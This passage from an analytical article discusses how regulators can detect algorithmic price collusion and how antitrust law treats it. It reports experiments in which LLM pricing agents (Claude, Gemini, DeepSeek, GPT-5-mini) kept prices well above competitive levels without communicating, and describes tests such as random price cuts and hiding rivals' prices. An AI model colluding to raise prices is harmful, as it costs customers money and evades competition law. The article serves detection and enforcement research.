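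Across 1,800 pairs of trained programs, three measures of this pattern had correlations between 0.57 and 0.67 in absolute value with the usual profit-based measure of collusion. The method requires no data on costs or demand, but it misses collusion in which the punishment is permanent, because the programs then never return to the high price. In the example with three prices, 27 of the 28 stable pairs of strategies that the method classed as competitive were collusion of this kind.

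A more intrusive test is to make one live program cut its price at random times and watch how the others respond. Competitive sellers also react to price cuts, so a reaction alone isn't evidence of collusion. In the simulated market, if one of two competitive sellers cuts its price from $1.47 to $1.37, the other's most profitable immediate response is to cut its own to about $1.43. It should return to $1.47 once the first seller's cut ends. If it drops well below $1.43, or keeps its price low afterward, that looks more like punishment of its rival.

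Because the price cuts are timed at random, a cost change can't have caused both the cut and the response. Redrawing the times of the cuts by the same random rule gives the null distribution, just as redrawing the assignments does when partners are assigned at random. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* uses simulations to make another useful comparison, between the reactions of trained and untrained programs. The paper also cites work by Epivent and Lambin in which algorithms punished price rises as well as cuts, even when their prices were below the competitive level, so the investigator should insert random rises too.

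A lack of punishment doesn't show that prices are competitive either. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had inexpensive language models from four companies set prices in markets with four sellers. Markets run entirely by Claude earned 79 per cent of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, and those run entirely by Gemini earned 72 per cent. After the first 30 rounds, however, Claude lowered its price after only 18 per cent of new undercuts by rivals, and Gemini after only 22 per cent. These undercuts arose during play, so random cuts might have produced different reactions.

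### Hiding prices and replacing a model

The investigator can also change what one program observes or replace that program with another. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) made such changes in the market where the competitive price was $1.47 and the two sellers' joint profit would be highest at a price of about $1.92.

The sellers ran on a small open-source DeepSeek model and could not exchange messages. Patient agents were prompted to weigh future profits nearly as much as current ones, and myopic agents to consider only current profit. Each set-up ran ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds.

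| Two sellers | Average price | Above competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| Both myopic | $1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient, one myopic | $1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, one unable to see its rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Patient language model and Q-learning program, no longer learning | $1.51 | 2% |
| Patient language model and Q-learning program, still learning | $1.58 | 8% |
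| Both patient, one using a smaller version of the model | $1.78 | 21% |

Q-learning is an older method in which a program learns by trial and error how profitable each price is in each situation. The Q-learning programs had trained against copies of themselves, and their prices never settled when they faced a language model.

Hiding the rival's prices from one seller removed about two-thirds of the increase, which suggests that reacting to those prices helped keep them high. The remaining 7 per cent may not be collusion. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the seller without price data started at $1.60 and stayed there. Its rival settled at $1.55, close to its most profitable reply of about $1.53. An arbitrary starting price and a near-optimal response to it would therefore explain most of the remaining increase.

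The size of the effect depends on the model. In five runs with GPT-5-mini, two patient agents set prices 57 per cent above the competitive level, and hiding one seller's view reduced this only to 42 per cent. Telling both agents to avoid collusion lowered the average price to $1.04, barely above cost.

Keppo and colleagues also tested larger markets and concluded that adding competitors weakens collusion. However, they compared every market with the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, so this comparison understates how far prices in the larger markets rose above the competitive level.

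| Patient sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that number | Increase reported | Increase against the right benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 3% | 15% |

Three sellers reached the exact price that maximises their joint profit, and four sellers priced as far above the competitive level as two did. Prices among five sellers never settled, so the figure for them is the lowest price in the final round, and their average was probably higher. Having more sellers did make it harder to settle on a price, but the evidence that five sellers compete normally is weak.

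Lee's more recent experiments mixed models from different companies. Each market ran 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. The collusion index in the table is 0 when sellers earn competitive profits and 1 when they earn monopoly profits. It can be negative if prices fall below the competitive level or rise so high that customers stop buying.

| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average for the same models in separate markets |
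|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Profits can thus be higher or lower when models are mixed, depending on which models they are. Lee emphasises the drop in profits in the market with all four models, but none of the seven differences is significant after a correction for multiple testing. An investigator who replaces one seller's model and sees prices fall therefore can't conclude that the original sellers were coordinating, because the new model may just tend to set lower prices.

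### High prices without coordination

In Lee's experiments, sellers using Gemini opened at exactly $3.00 and sellers using Claude opened at exactly $2.50, in all 220 cases for each model. Both prices were above the monopoly price of $2.05. The sellers had not yet seen any rival's price, so their high and identical openings came from shared training. In four of the 20 markets run entirely by Gemini, the price stayed at $3.00, more than a cartel would have charged, and each seller earned less than half of its competitive profit.

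Programs that learn separately can also reach high prices if their experiments happen to coincide. Hansen, Misra and Pai showed this in 2021 for programs that test different prices and learn from the resulting profits. In a two-seller version of the market used for Harrington's formulas, a seller that raises its price by $1 loses two units of sales if its rival's price stays the same, but only one if its rival also raises its price by $1. If two programs ignore each other but always make the same price changes at the same time, each will conclude that customers are half as sensitive to price as they are. Both will then settle on the monopoly price of $6.50 instead of $5.00.

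Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, study an even simpler case. Two programs repeatedly choose between a high price and a low one. Each keeps track of the average profit from its own past choices and has no information about its rival, or even that a rival exists. For example, the profits might be as follows:

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
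| Seller charges high | 0.8 | 0 |
| Seller charges low | 1 | 0.4 |

The low price earns more whatever the rival does. But if the two programs are identical and involve no randomness, they make the same choice every time. Each program's average profit is then 0.8 from the high price and 0.4 from the low one, so it learns to charge the high price.

The programs don't have to match perfectly. If the rival makes the same choice 90 per cent of the time, the high price earns 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 on average, and the low price earns 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46. If the rival matches only half the time, the averages are 0.40 and 0.70, and the low price looks better. The break-even point is about 71 per cent.

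Douglas and colleagues prove that two identical programs without randomness always end up at the high price. Two programs that keep making random choices never do in the long run, and programs whose randomness fades sometimes do. Small differences between the programs, such as how they break ties, may not prevent high prices.

These programs would probably fail several of the earlier tests. They change prices at the same time, so a test against a null model that keeps only activity would flag them. They also have high regret, because each could earn 1 instead of 0.8 by charging the low price while its rival charged the high one. Yet they have no agreement and don't reward or punish each other. They do adjust to each other in a sense, since each program's profits depend on its rival's price, but the same is true of any two competitors.

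Staggering the sellers' price updates may help to separate this kind of learning from deliberate punishment. In simulations from *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, programs that ignored their rivals' prices stopped reaching collusive prices when they updated at different times, while programs that could see a rival's current price still reached them. If staggering brings prices down, coincidental learning becomes a more likely explanation. However, programs that saw only a rival's average price also needed closely matched updates to collude.

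Customers pay the same high price whether the programs punish undercutting or their learning is merely synchronized. A regulator worried about harm therefore has reason to act even when the evidence of coordination is weak. Under current law, though, the outcome of a case can depend on which of the two happened.

### What the law asks

The main US law against price fixing, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, requires an agreement, so rivals may legally keep prices high by watching and matching one another. Courts call this conscious parallelism. Sethi explains in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that a ban on this practice could punish normal reactions to rising costs, and that enforcing it might require judges to set prices or restrict public price information.

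Courts can infer an agreement from parallel behaviour if there are also "plus factors", such as actions that would be against a firm's interest unless its rivals did the same. None of the usual plus factors is present when programs learn high prices in the way Douglas and colleagues describe. A firm can still break the law by acting alone. Sethi reports that in the case over Amazon's Nessie algorithm, the court let the Federal Trade Commission's claim proceed but treated the conduct as one-sided and required evidence of anticompetitive intent.

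Courts have disagreed about sellers that share a vendor. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled against customers who objected to hotels' use of the same price-recommendation service, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Sethi reads the decision as treating the hotels' conduct as conscious parallelism. Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, notes that plaintiffs have also done badly in other hotel cases, while cases against landlords that used the same rent-setting software have survived early attempts to dismiss them.

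The best-known landlord case involves the software company RealPage. The US Justice Department accused RealPage and several landlords of unlawfully agreeing to share information, which is a different claim from price fixing. In November 2025, the department announced a proposed settlement that would bar RealPage's software from using competitors' private data to set current rents, and from training on such data until they are at least a year old. A settlement doesn't decide whether using the same pricing software counts as an agreement.

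Sethi argues that courts could ban software designed to keep prices above the competitive level. Firms can't avoid seeing public prices, but they can avoid using such software, and banning it wouldn't require courts to set prices or give up the benefits of automated pricing. Sethi would let courts infer an agreement from the program's code, its behaviour in simulations or, for a shared vendor, Harrington's adoption test.

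Against this view, a firm may have good reasons to buy the software even if none of its rivals use it, because responding better to changing demand can raise its profits. Harrington makes the same point about giving private data to a vendor, which some plaintiffs have presented as a plus factor. A firm that gets better prices in return doesn't need a promise that its rivals will share their data too. The vendor's conversations with customers about prices are also weak evidence, since customers pay it for pricing advice.

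The case against treating shared software as sufficient evidence of an agreement seems stronger, because that standard would include firms that adopted the software independently, perhaps with no effect on average prices. Shared software is much more serious when there is also evidence that firms adopted it because they expected their rivals to. Harrington gives two examples of suspicious contracts, one that takes effect only if enough competitors sign up and one whose fee falls as more of them do. Similar evidence would be a message in which the vendor promised each firm prices above the competitive level and made clear that its rivals had received the same promise.

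European law may require less. In the *Eturas* case, described in Harrington's 2024 paper, a booking platform told travel agencies that it had capped their discounts. The EU's highest court held that judges could presume that agencies that knew of the message had taken part, unless they publicly distanced themselves, reported it or produced other evidence against the presumption.

In legal terms, a null-model result is mainly evidence of parallel behaviour. It can show that activity levels, market-wide news or a shared vendor don't fully explain the parallels, if the analyst has controlled for those properly. By itself it is not a plus factor, because it contains no evidence that any firm acted against its own interest or exchanged promises. *Missing Bids* makes a similar point about statistical tests of auction data, which help regulators find suspicious firms but don't replace the concrete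 evidence needed for a prosecution.

The result is most useful for deciding where to look for that evidence. If ten of a vendor's 50 customers still stand out after a shuffle within the vendor's customer base, an investigator has good reason to request those ten firms' contracts and messages first. The other 40 can serve as a comparison group, because clauses or promises that appear only in the ten firms' files would be harder to explain as part of the vendor's ordinary business.
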